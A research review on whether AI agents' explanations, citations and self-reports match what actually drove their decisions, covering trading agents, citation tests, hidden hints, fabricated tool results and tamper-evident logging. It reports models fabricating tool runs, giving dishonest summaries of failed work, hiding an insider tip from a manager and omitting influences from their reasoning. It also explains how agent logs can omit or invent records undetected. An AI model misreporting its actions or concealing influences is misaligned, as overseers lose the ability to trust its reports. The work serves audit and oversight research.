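Suppose the base probability of an event is 40%, or odds of 0.67 to 1, and the model judges an article 3.5 times as likely to appear if the event will happen as if it won't. Multiplying gives odds of 2.33 to 1, or 70%. If the model's other judgements stay fixed, removing the article returns the forecast to exactly 40%, without repeat runs.

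This makes an item's effect on the final calculation certain, but the model still has to judge how strong each item is, and it could base the 3.5 on something it remembers from training. If two articles report the same news and the formula treats them as independent, the forecast rises to 89%, although the second article adds no new information. The record would correctly show that both articles affected the forecast, but the forecast would be too high.

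### Profits after the training cutoff

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether trading agents respond to the market data they receive or recall what happened next. They ran five published agent designs on GPT-4o (now an old model), whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded Nasdaq-100 shares over two quarters of 2021 and two quarters of 2024. The market rose by similar amounts in both periods (13.8% and 13.4%), but the agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower in 2024.

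Look-ahead leakage would explain such a fall, since GPT-4o had probably read about the 2021 prices in training. But two six-month periods can differ in many ways, such as which shares did well, even when the overall market rises by the same amount.

The researchers then altered what the agents saw at 30 points in the history of each of ten large US shares. They changed or removed events such as earnings reports, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and altered financial indicators. Depending on the design, 69% to 82% of the predictions stayed the same. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly reproducing memorised patterns.

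This conclusion needs a comparison with unchanged inputs, which the study doesn't report. If an agent repeats its prediction 80% of the time on unchanged inputs, a rate of 80% after an alteration suggests that the alteration had no effect. If it always repeats its prediction on unchanged inputs, the same rate means that the alteration changed one prediction in five. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, describes an experiment in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs between 50% and 96% of the time, so both readings are possible.

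The agents may also have been right not to respond to some of the alterations. An agent that ignores one altered indicator because the company's earnings are excellent is weighing the evidence rather than reciting from memory. Li and colleagues did not examine the agents' rationales, but their results give a reason to doubt those explanations. If an agent makes the same prediction after its price history is replaced with random movements, it probably didn't need that history, even if its rationale cites a price trend.

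### Reasons that disappear with the company's name

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents only prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from them for 300 large Chinese shares, with no news, company accounts or business descriptions. A reason that mentions a company's brand or industry must therefore have come from the model's training.

The researchers replaced company names, dates or both with neutral labels, and compared the reasons one model, Step-3.5-Flash, gave for its orders.

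| What the agent could see | Example of a reason for an order |
|---|---|
| Real names and real dates | Kweichow Moutai is a "liquor leader" with low volatility |
| Real names only | The "rare-earth sector" is worth holding |
| Real dates only | "current valuation is reasonable" |
| Neither | The share rose 27.4% in 20 days with low volatility |

When company names were hidden, the agent's explanations stopped mentioning brand names and industries. With only dates visible, the agent still wrote about valuations and "fundamental support". Those claims fail the availability check because the agent had no data on either and was no longer told which company it was buying. The examples stuck to the supplied figures only when both names and dates were hidden.

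The researchers chose these 14 examples and did not count how often each kind of reason appeared. The study is also narrower than its summary suggests. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, traded with names and dates hidden, but the comparison of rationales uses only Step-3.5-Flash.

In one version of the experiment, the agent saw the list of shares and its own account but no market data. It traded when the company names were real and held only cash when they were hidden, so the names must have caused those trades. This is better evidence than a change in the rationale, which doesn't establish that the company's name drove the order.

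When the agent could look up market data, it traded in both conditions and had similar median losses, 2.11% with real names and dates and 1.83% without them. This might mean that it chose many of the same shares either way and that the brand stories it cited didn't influence its choices. The researchers would need to compare the orders to check, because different portfolios can produce similar returns.

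### Mentions of news and effects of news

*LiveTradeBench* tested 21 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in live markets over 50 trading days in 2025. The agents divided imaginary money among 15 US shares and funds, or among contracts on the prediction market Polymarket. To check that the agents were not choosing at random, the researchers calculated what each would have earned using the portfolio it had chosen one to 16 days earlier. Delays lowered returns on Polymarket by about two percentage points, but a two-day delay raised returns on US shares by 0.03 points.

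The Polymarket result suggests that the agents were responding to recent information, but it can't show that this information was news. A delay makes an agent's price data as out of date as its news, so an agent that followed prices and ignored every headline could produce the same result.

By the researchers' count, the agents' rationales mentioned news most often, but this doesn't show that news drove their trades. On 28 August 2025, technology shares were rising and the agents were moving out of cash. GPT-4.1 explained that it was buying more Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta because of "strong earnings momentum and positive analyst sentiment". It may have bought them for that reason, or it may have bought them because their prices were rising and then used the news to explain the purchase. Either way, the rationale would count as a mention of news. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers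 would have to hide the news, leave the prices in place and see whether the agent still bought.

News and prices often carry the same information. In *Track or Follow?*, Feng (2026) found that 72% of news items about earnings appeared after the company's own filing, and that items written by outside contributors often reported the price move itself. A model's judgements of the news had a correlation of 0.119 with the market's reaction around the announcement, but only 0.023 with the reaction measured from the first trade after the item was published. The price may already reflect most of what such an article reports by the time an agent reads it, which could explain why hiding the headlines barely changed how often Wang's agents sold shares after bad news.

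News can still matter when the price hasn't reacted. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) tested three recent models on 108 market situations, three times each. The agent held 300 shares, and the situations differed in the company, the price change over the last five minutes and whether the position was losing money. Half included a headline reporting that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts.

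GPT-5.6 Luna never traded without the headline, so any trade it made in the matching situations with the headline probably depended on it. DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89% of cases without any headline when its position was losing money and the price had just fallen 6%. If it sold in the same situation with the headline and cited the investigation, it would usually be citing evidence it didn't need to reach that decision. The same rationale could therefore be accurate for one model but not for another. The test asked only for orders, so it doesn't show what reasons the models would have given.

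### Pleasant pictures and risky choices

An experiment with irrelevant pictures gives the clearest evidence of an outside influence on an investment choice. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid or lost $10. The models had to work out from past results whether the stock was good, paying out 75% of the time, or bad, paying out 25% of the time.

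If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars. A model that maximizes expected payoff should therefore choose the stock only when *p* is above 0.8.

Before each choice, the model was given a randomly selected picture and described the memories that the picture brought to mind. The pictures ranged from happy scenes, such as a marriage proposal, to distressing ones, and the instructions stated that they had nothing to do with the investment. After choosing, the model was told what the stock had paid and estimated the probability that the stock was good.

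Pleasant pictures made the models more likely to choose the stock. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by pleasantness and estimated that each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. The reported effect of 16.8 points is ten times that, but the lowest and highest groups are only nine steps apart, which gives about 15 points, still a large effect. By the same method, the models' stated probability changed by only about 0.3 points, and it stayed close to the mathematically correct value.

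The timing of the questions explains part of this contrast. The model chose soon after describing the picture but gave its probability only after seeing the payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability right after the picture, the picture's pleasantness had a small but detectable effect on the probability too.

The pictures seem to have influenced the models' choices through the memories that the models described. Models shown the same picture chose the stock more often when their description was more positive. Once Zheng accounted for the tone of the description, the picture's pleasantness had no detectable effect of its own. A conversation log would therefore contain the text that probably influenced the choice, even though that text had nothing to do with the stock.

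The models answered only "stock" or "bond" and never gave reasons, so there was no rationale that could have omitted the picture. But a model that justified its choice by its stated probability would have left out the picture, which made the choice more likely. The models also often chose the stock when their stated probability was below 0.8, which would not have justified the choice.

An agent can also leave out an influence that it has written about elsewhere. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 played a trader under pressure and received an insider tip. It traded on the tip more often than not, and seldom admitted this to its manager. Unlike the pictures, the tip was an obvious reason to trade, and GPT-4 had a motive to conceal it.

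### How far the results apply to current models

Several of these results come from models that are small or that newer models have since outperformed. The table shows which models each study used and whether the study compared the agents' reasons with a change in the evidence.

| Study | Models | What changed | Reasons compared with the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | Forecaster with 8 billion parameters | Articles removed or added | Yes |
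| *One Fabrication Is Enough* | GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash | Fabricated article added | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Step-3.5-Flash | Names and dates hidden | Yes, in selected examples |
| *Profit Mirage* | GPT-4o | News, prices and indicators altered | No |
| *LiveTradeBench* | 21 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Trades delayed | No, mentions counted separately |
| Zheng | GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 | Irrelevant picture shown | No |
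| *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* | GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Headline added | No |

Newer models may be less prone to some of these errors. In Zheng's experiment, the pictures affected the GPT-5 models less than the older ones, and the newer models' choices were closer to what their stated probabilities implied. However, a model that makes better choices may still explain them badly.

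The audit by Zhang and Stadie is the only one of these studies to compare rationales with changed evidence in models as recent as GPT-5.6. It used articles fabricated to bear directly on the question, and an agent is especially likely to cite such articles. An agent may be less likely to cite an ordinary article that shifts its forecast by a few points. To test this, researchers would need to remove genuine articles from a current frontier model's context, run each version dozens of times, and check directly which articles the rationales cite. They would also need a baseline from rerunning decisions on identical inputs, which Ren and colleagues found in only a handful of the trading studies they reviewed.

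## Results for cited documents, tool calls and self-reports

Question-answering systems and tool-using agents often make more specific claims than forecasters and traders do, for example that a sentence came from a certain passage or that a tool returned a certain number. Researchers can check many of these claims against a record.

### Citations that follow copied words

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of the paper discussed earlier, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tested whether Command R+ cites passages it did not use. Cohere trained this 104-billion-parameter model to answer from documents and cite them. The model answered 1,444 real user questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then copied a cited phrase, typically about four tokens long, into another passage, a test that Khan and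 Bhuyan later adapted for the Joker question.

In one example, the phrase was "Carl Weathers", the name of the actor who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, and the other passage described Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. Command R+ cited the Nixon passage for the name, along with the two passages it had cited before.

The model cited unrelated passages like this one in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% (273 of 476) when the researchers added the phrase to a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited. The paper's abstract says that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness, but this figure covers only doctored passages in the condition with the highest rate, and the researchers had dropped answers that no longer contained the phrase. It does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. Command R+ cited three documents per statement on average,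 so it could add the doctored passage while still citing the ones it had used.

Khan and Bhuyan ruled out such additions by requiring exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could cite the doctored passage only by dropping its original citation. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On the question set mentioned earlier, citations moved to the doctored passage for 14% of claims. The rates were 14.8% and 9.1% on two other sets of Wikipedia questions, and 2.9% on questions about other web text. All four rates are far below 57%, but the model, the citation rule and the way of counting all changed, so it is unclear which change caused the difference.

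Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the earlier study lacked, using the same context without the copied words. In one version of the test, they copied the words into a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. It did so 100% of the time without the copied words, so the high rate came entirely from the researchers' choice of passages.

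The researchers then tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. None of the 12 comparisons showed a significant improvement in citations, and one agent, R-Search, did worse by 3.0 percentage points on web text. The study could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it may have missed smaller improvements. The agents were also given fixed passages, whereas in training they had run their own searches.

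Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that citing the doctored passage could count as following instructions, because the prompt told the model to answer from the passages and the doctored one contained the words of the claim. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. The test is also weak evidence about the original citation, because a model might choose its citations by matching words and still have taken the answer from the passage it first cited.

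Layout can affect citations too. In an agentic search experiment in *CITECHOICE* (2026), turning prose into a bulleted list without changing any words raised the citation rate by 6.7 percentage points. The list may have made the text easier to use as well as easier to cite, so the citations were not necessarily wrong. But more frequent citation doesn't mean that a document contains better evidence.

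### Removing what an agent cited

*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) reports a removal test on an agent that explores a knowledge graph, a network of people, places and other entities linked by facts. The agent, built on Mistral Small 4, visited about 12 entities per question and cited about two. The researchers excluded five questions that the model could answer from memory, leaving 25.

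The agent answered 76% of these correctly. When the researchers removed the entities it had cited and reran it, accuracy fell to 36%. When they instead removed the same number of randomly chosen uncited entities, accuracy was 84%. The cited entities therefore mattered far more than the uncited ones, which is good evidence that the agent had used many of them.

It is less clear whether the citations were complete. When the researchers removed the entities that the agent had visited but not cited, accuracy fell to 68%, and they conclude that this uncited material had also shaped the answers. But with 25 questions, the drop amounts to two correct answers. Removing the uncited entities changed 32% of the answers, compared with 31% for the random removal. The random removal took away only about two entities per question, compared with about ten uncited ones, so a fair control would have removed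 more.

One stricter version of the agent could cite only entities it had visited, and a second had to submit its evidence before answering. When the researchers deleted everything except the cited entities, accuracy fell from 72% to 24% for the first version and from 80% to 28% for the second. Much of this loss may have come from deleting the links the agents needed to find the evidence. When the researchers restored the graph and blocked only the uncited text, the first version scored 64% and the second 60%.

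### Citations attached after writing

Some systems write an answer first, then search for documents that support each sentence. Wallat and colleagues call the resulting citations unfaithful by design, because a document that the system finds after writing the answer cannot have influenced it. The search may return a document that the model read earlier, but the system still cites it because it matches the sentence, and has no information about whether the model used it.

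Systems that add citations after writing can still be good at finding support. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared them with systems that cite while writing, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, systems that added citations afterwards found 74% of the reference citations, compared with 27% for systems that cited while writing. Citation correctness was lower for the systems that added citations afterwards, at 75% compared with 94%.

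Saxena and colleagues recommend starting with the post-hoc approach in high-stakes work. This is sensible for a reader who wants to verify a claim, but it does not show what the claim was based on. A system that cites while writing can cite the sources it used, although Wallat and colleagues' experiment shows that it may not.

### Contradicted reasoning and corrected errors

Other researchers have altered a model's reasoning rather than its documents. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step of a GPT-4o agent's reasoning and let the agent continue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rated how similar the new answer was to the original, from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score is one minus this similarity, and Khanzadeh counted a violation when the answer stayed nearly the same.

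| Subject | Average faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but its overall violation rate of 77% is for 30 audited traces, so the percentages in the table may be based on few cases.

In one case, Khanzadeh made the agent start from the claim that humans do not cause climate change. Its final answer was almost the same as before (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that the agent already had its answer and added the reasoning to justify it.

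However, the agent may have corrected a false premise. Khanzadeh notes that agents often identified the contradiction in later steps and returned to their usual answer. If the agent wrote that the first step was wrong and reasoned on from there, its text could be an accurate account of how it reached the answer, but if it went from the denial to the opposite conclusion without comment, the text would not explain the answer. The similarity score is the same in both cases, so an auditor would have to read the later steps to tell them apart. An agent that accepted the denial and gave a false answer would score as more faithful than one that corrected it.

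Han and colleagues tried to allow for open corrections in RFEval, which has 7,186 problems. They inserted a flawed argument at the start of each model's reasoning. To pass, the model had to explain what was wrong with its earlier position whenever it changed position, and the inserted argument had to change the position the model took in its reasoning or its answer. The models failed 49.7% of the time. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of its tests and gpt-oss-120b passed 28%.

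Under the second condition, a model fails even if it openly rejects the flawed argument and returns to its original position, because its position has not changed. But most failures came from inconsistency after the argument was inserted. These include silent corrections, where a model follows the flawed argument in its reasoning and then gives a different answer without explanation. Inconsistency was comparatively rare when the researchers did not alter the reasoning, so the 49.7% figure does not apply to ordinary output.

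Mathematics had one of the lowest pass rates in RFEval, at 28%, but in Project Ariadne it was the subject in which GPT-4o's answers depended most on its reasoning. A model scores well in Project Ariadne if it follows a false step to a new answer, even if its text is incoherent, while RFEval also requires coherence.

Training may also affect the results. Adding reinforcement learning to models that had already learned from worked examples lowered the RFEval pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo 3 7B. Han and colleagues suggest that this training mainly rewards a correct, well-formatted answer, whether or not the reasoning leads to it. Khan and Bhuyan give a similar explanation for why their search agents cited no more faithfully than the original model.

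### Tool results that no tool returned

An agent can also cite an action it never took. In 2025 the research lab Transluce reported in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. When a user questioned one such claim, the model replied that it had run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

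*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared agents' claims with logs from simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. It tested 13 models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Agents reported a tool result without running any tool in 0% of runs with GPT-4o, the lowest rate, and 42.5% with Hermes 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the highest. These figures are minimums because the automatic detection rule missed some cases.

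The program running the models largely caused the missing tool calls. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model made no tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The program accepted the answer and ended the run without carrying out the request, so any tool result in the answer was the model's prediction of what the tool would return. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this program but in 93.5% with a standard function-calling format.

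People missed many of these false reports. Three annotators judged answers using only a description of each task, and their majority verdict differed from Gurram's log-based check in 18 of 85 runs. The correct tool results supported the log-based check in 16 of the 18 and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result.

Gurram also found that agents relied on the tool results they did receive. The program changed one detail of the agent's first tool call, for example requesting the weather in Manchester when the question was about London. In runs where all the calls worked, the error rate was 71%, compared with 26% for the same tasks without the change. It was rare for an agent to notice the mismatch and repeat the call correctly. In many of these runs, the result drove the answer but did not support it, because it came from the altered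 call.

Agents report tool failures much more accurately when the tool signals them. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tools that never returned a usable value. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either gave a value anyway or refused for a made-up reason, such as a policy. It never did this when the tool returned an explicit error, but did so in 45.3% of cases when the tool reported success and replaced the value with "[REDACTED]".

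Some of these reports are less serious than an invented number. Sethi and colleagues also count a model as fabricating when it passes on a corrupted value, such as an account balance of "#Zx!!". That answer matches the log exactly, so a check that only compares answers with logs would pass it.

Answers based on partial data are hard to catch for a similar reason. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), DeepSeek fabricated less than the other models overall, but still did so in 27.2% of runs where the tool returned only part of the data. An automatic monitor largely missed these fabrications because they were consistent with what the agent had received. Most fabrication occurred when agents had retried a failed call at most once, which suggests that they usually accepted the faulty output.

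Across ten combinations of model and software, Lin and colleagues found that agents often stopped investigating early or acted before establishing the evidence they needed. Once they had that evidence, they usually carried out single actions correctly. If an agent acts early and later cites evidence it should have collected first, the citation fails the availability check.

Newer models do much better in some tests of this kind. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of tests that called for a capability it lacked, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and results, while Mythos Preview said it didn't have the tool.

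Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from a later Anthropic evaluation, in which models summarised coding sessions that had ended with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. These tests are designed to tempt the model to misreport, so the rates in ordinary use may differ.

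### The same decision from different evidence

The original abstract of *Replayable Financial Agents* reported a correlation of 0.45 between determinism (how consistently an agent behaves when a task is repeated) and faithfulness to the evidence. The results came from 74 combinations of model and task, covering 12 models. They seemed to suggest that an agent that makes the same decision every time may be following the evidence.

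Khatchadourian (2026) dropped this correlation in a later revision. The revision explains that the faithfulness score in the logs recorded only whether the agent's decision matched a label the author had given the case. An agent could match the label without using the evidence, so the correlation did not measure reliance on evidence.

The revision covers 2,957 runs on invented compliance alerts and data errors. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in every run for 84% of the data errors, but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. The 84% is uncertain because the program recorded "quarantine" whenever it could not read the agent's decision on a data error, and these entries look the same in the logs as real decisions.

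For a follow-up, *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each case and kept fuller records. On average, 95% of GPT-5.6 Terra's runs and 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's gave the most common decision for the case, but only 52% and 45% followed the most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results.

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 referred a data error to a person in all three runs. In two of them, its search of past fixes returned a record of 50 earlier cases with the same outcome. In the other, it used different search terms and found nothing. A rationale citing that record could pass the availability check in the first two runs but would fail it in the other, so an auditor cannot use one run's log to check another run's explanation. The agent made the same decision without the record, so it may not have needed it, but three runs are too few to tell.

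Agreement between runs can't reveal missing records, either. When Khatchadourian deleted the same tool calls from the record of every repeat, the agreement score stayed perfect.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can test for uncited influences by adding a known one. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Across six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint an average of 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

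Both models are now old. In the audit by Zhang and Stadie described earlier, newer models, including GPT-5.6, gave a planted news event as the reason for 95% of their stock forecasts. The tests differ, so the two results don't show that models have become more open. Chen and colleagues counted only changed answers, while the audit counted every forecast. Forecasters are also supposed to weigh the news, so citing an article is normal. A hint that gives away an exam answer is not a good reason for choosing it, so a model may leave the hint out of its explanation. To measure progress, researchers would have to give the same hints to old and new models.

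### When self-reports are accurate

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, found that models can partly report how they make decisions. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose between options such as flats or loans according to randomly generated weights, for example giving natural light more weight than quiet surroundings. The training consisted of example choices and never stated the weights. The researchers knew the weights, so they could check the models' reports against them.

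When asked how much each attribute mattered, the models gave weights that partly matched the ones they had learned. Further training on accurate reports improved the match, including for kinds of decisions not covered in that training. But like the people in the housing studies, the models were reporting how they generally weighed attributes listed in the question. A model could do this well and still be wrong about why it made a particular choice.

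Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) came closer to the auditor's question in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained models to describe the results of tests on their own workings, including how much particular parts of the input had influenced an output. Models generally explained themselves better than other models could explain them, just as people in the housing studies knew their own weights better than observers did. A model that could reliably predict the result of a removal test would save an auditor many runs, but researchers would still need real removal tests to train it and check its predictions.

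Simple reports can be accurate without extra training. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt requiring the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Misreporting fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, and the model's statement was correct at least 99.7% of the time. But every tool call in the benchmark failed, so a model that always answered FAILED would have been correct every time. The statement is useful only if the model also answers OK when a tool works.

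Sethi and colleagues' experiment gives the best evidence of all these experiments about what makes a report accurate, because it kept the model and the questions the same. The model reported failures correctly when the tool stated them outright or when the prompt gave it a standard way to report them. It did worst when it had to infer that a call marked as successful had returned nothing useful.

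Other differences are less certain because they come from comparing separate studies. Models seem to report better on things they were asked to weigh, such as a flat's natural light, than on things they weren't asked to weigh, such as a hint. The housing and stocking studies suggest the same pattern in people. It also seems to matter what the training rewards. Plunkett and colleagues improved their models' reports by training on the reports themselves, but rewarding correct answers did not make Khan and Bhuyan's search agents cite more faithfully.

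By these standards, the trading agent should be better at reporting that its search returned an article than at reporting that the article made it buy. The agent can read the search result in its context, but nothing there records what it would have done without the article.

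## What has to be recorded for the check to be possible

The tests for availability, use and timing each depend on particular texts, settings and times, and these determine what a developer should record.

### Working back from the tests

To check availability, an auditor needs the exact text that the program sent to the model and the time it was sent. Many logs instead keep a hash, a short fingerprint that a formula such as SHA-256 computes from the text. Changing one comma gives a different hash, and nobody can recover the text from the hash. If the developer kept only the article's hash and the site then edited the page, the auditor could tell that the page had changed but not what the agent had read.

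A replay needs everything else that shaped the model's output: the exact model version, its settings, the instructions, the tool definitions, earlier tool results and the portfolio. Some providers also return the model's hidden reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the program sends back with the next call. If the log leaves out those blocks, the saved input to call 7 is incomplete.

To judge a rationale, an auditor also needs to know when the agent wrote it and whether the program running the agent replaced it. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of agents that decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The model behind each agent wrote an answer and a one-sentence reason. The program then drew the agent's action at random, using the probabilities the model gave the two options, so the action could contradict the reason. When other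 agents were going to see the reason, the program discarded it and asked the model for a new one that fitted the action.

In runs where agents could see one another's reasons, honest agents (those the researchers had not planted to push for dismissal) made 92,874 decisions. The program obtained a replacement reason for 11.0% of them and left the reason empty for another 16.2%. Magistrali and Shani call the replacements post hoc justifications. The 11.0% rate comes from their unusual way of choosing actions, so it doesn't estimate how often trading agents rationalize. But unless the log marks the replacements, an auditor can't tell them from reasons the model wrote before the program chose the action.

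The order of the text within one output matters too. Magistrali and Shani's prompt asked for the answer first and the reason second, so even the original reasons followed an answer. A trading agent may write "200 shares" before it writes why. Tamper-evident logs often sort each record's fields into a standard order so that identical records produce the same hash. Sorting erases the order in which the model wrote the fields, so the log should also keep the raw output.

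### A record of the 14:03:10 trade

This invented record covers call 7, in which the agent ordered the shares.

```
record number      412
call               7 (run 88)
input sent         14:02:42.118, clock error under 1 ms
input text         full copy, SHA-256 3c9a...e1
article A17        characters 8,214 to 12,960 of the input
                   search returned it 14:02:41.204
                   site published it 13:58:00
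model              examplemodel-2026-10-02, provider request 7f31
settings           temperature 1.0, limit 4,000 tokens, no seed
program            agent 3.2, prompt 18, tool definitions 9
state              portfolio and prices at 14:02:42, search archive 551
output text        full copy, SHA-256 a07d...4c
reasoning          provider's summary, encrypted original
action             buy 200 shares, sent 14:03:10.342, broker order 90417
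rationale          "quarterly earnings beat forecasts (A17)"
rationale written  call 7, after the share count, before sending
rationale replaced no
previous hash      7be1...90
this hash          d552...1f
```

The character positions let an auditor find the article in the input and see whether the program shortened it. The order number links this record to the broker's own, which the developer did not write. In the other version of the purchase, where the agent found the article after placing the order, the "rationale written" line would read "call 9, 30 seconds after the order".

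The developer needs a record like this for every call, including those where the agent only searched. Without the input to call 6, an investigator couldn't test whether the agent would have bought the shares before it read the article.

### Hash chains, signatures and timestamps

A developer could later edit the record to make the article appear to arrive earlier. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by linking each record to the one before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula

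*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is record *i*, *h*ᵢ is its hash, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The developer and auditor use the chain as follows:

1. The program writes record 1 and computes its hash from the record and a fixed starting value.
2. It computes the hash of each later record from that record and the previous hash.
3. The auditor recomputes every hash and compares the results with the stored ones.

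If someone changes an arrival time in record 412, the record no longer matches its stored hash. Correcting that hash breaks the link to record 413, and so on to the end of the log. But a developer who controls the whole log can recompute every hash from record 412 onwards.

A digital signature restricts who can rewrite the chain of records. The program signs the records with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops an outsider, but not a developer who holds the secret key and can sign the new version.

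An independent timestamp closes much of that gap. The developer sends the latest hash to an outside service, which signs it together with the current time. The hash reveals almost nothing about the records, but if the developer later changes any of them, the recomputed hash will not match the stamped one.

The timestamp proves that the records existed by a certain time, not that the times written inside them are right. If the service stamps the log on the hour, the developer has until 15:00 to change the record of what happened at 14:03:10, so the timestamp can't show whether an article arrived 29 seconds before an order or 15 seconds after it. A program could obtain a timestamp for the input to call 7 before it sends the order. This would prove that the input text existed before the order was sent, but not that the model received it.

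*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compares several ways to obtain outside proof. According to the paper, a hash chain on storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for a company's internal audits. Two companies can use a timestamping service if they agree on one in advance. A public blockchain is useful when they have not agreed on anyone to trust. Stamping events on a blockchain in batches of 100 cost the researchers $2.30 per 100,000 events.

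### What an intact log can leave out

These methods protect records that the program has written, but they don't reveal events it never recorded. A chain that has lost its newest records still passes verification, because the remaining links are intact.

Shaw tested a system that approves or refuses agents' tool calls and records each decision in a database. When the database confirmed records before saving them to disk, crashes erased the records of seven decisions that the system had already sent to agents, yet every chain still verified. When the system waited for each record to reach the disk before answering, Shaw found no missing decisions in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, but the log contained 287 decisions that never reached the agent and 4,548 that arrived too late. A recorded approval therefore doesn't prove that the agent acted on it, so an auditor still needs the broker's record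 of the trade.

Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that nobody can check a claim about an agent until it specifies the policy it refers to, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The records may support the claim, contradict it, or leave it undecidable.

Zhao gives the example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. A person may have used that account, so these records can't settle whether the agent sent the fourth email. Even a valid log therefore can't establish that the agent sent only three.

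An agent may have taken only the approved actions in its log, or it may also have taken an unapproved action that its program didn't log. The log would be identical in both cases, so a check that uses only the log can't establish that every action had approval. A single unapproved email is enough to contradict that claim, provided that the approval records are complete for the period.

The claim to check in the example is that article A17 was in the input to the call that produced the 14:03:10 order. The model provider's copy of that input and the broker's order record would show whether this is true. If the provider has deleted its copy and the only evidence left is the developer's log, the claim would be undecidable under Zhao's approach rather than false.

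### Checking one log against another

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, to show that a log can have integrity without being complete. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made its program write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the program left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain flagged none of these 28 omissions and fabrications, while an outside log flagged all of them.

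The outside log recorded everything that passed between the program and the model, the processes the program started, and the files it changed. Dai and colleagues compared this log with the program's own. They counted a reply found only in the outside log as an omission and a sentence found only in the program's log as a fabrication.

The chain was bound to fail because the program computed the hashes from records that were already false. The outside log got its perfect score in the study's easiest test, where the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they checked one record at a time from runs with a different model and caught 109 of 115 altered records. They also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records under the exceptions they had defined beforehand, but only one after they added more exceptions. For a third model, they fixed all the rules in advance and caught 64 of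 66 altered records. The only discrepancies in the 84 unaltered records were real omissions.

Those omissions came from an unmodified version of SWE-agent, an agent program that accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, the program rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records of 19 of 28 runs lacked replies that the program had rejected for this or one other reason. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a log outsiders could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

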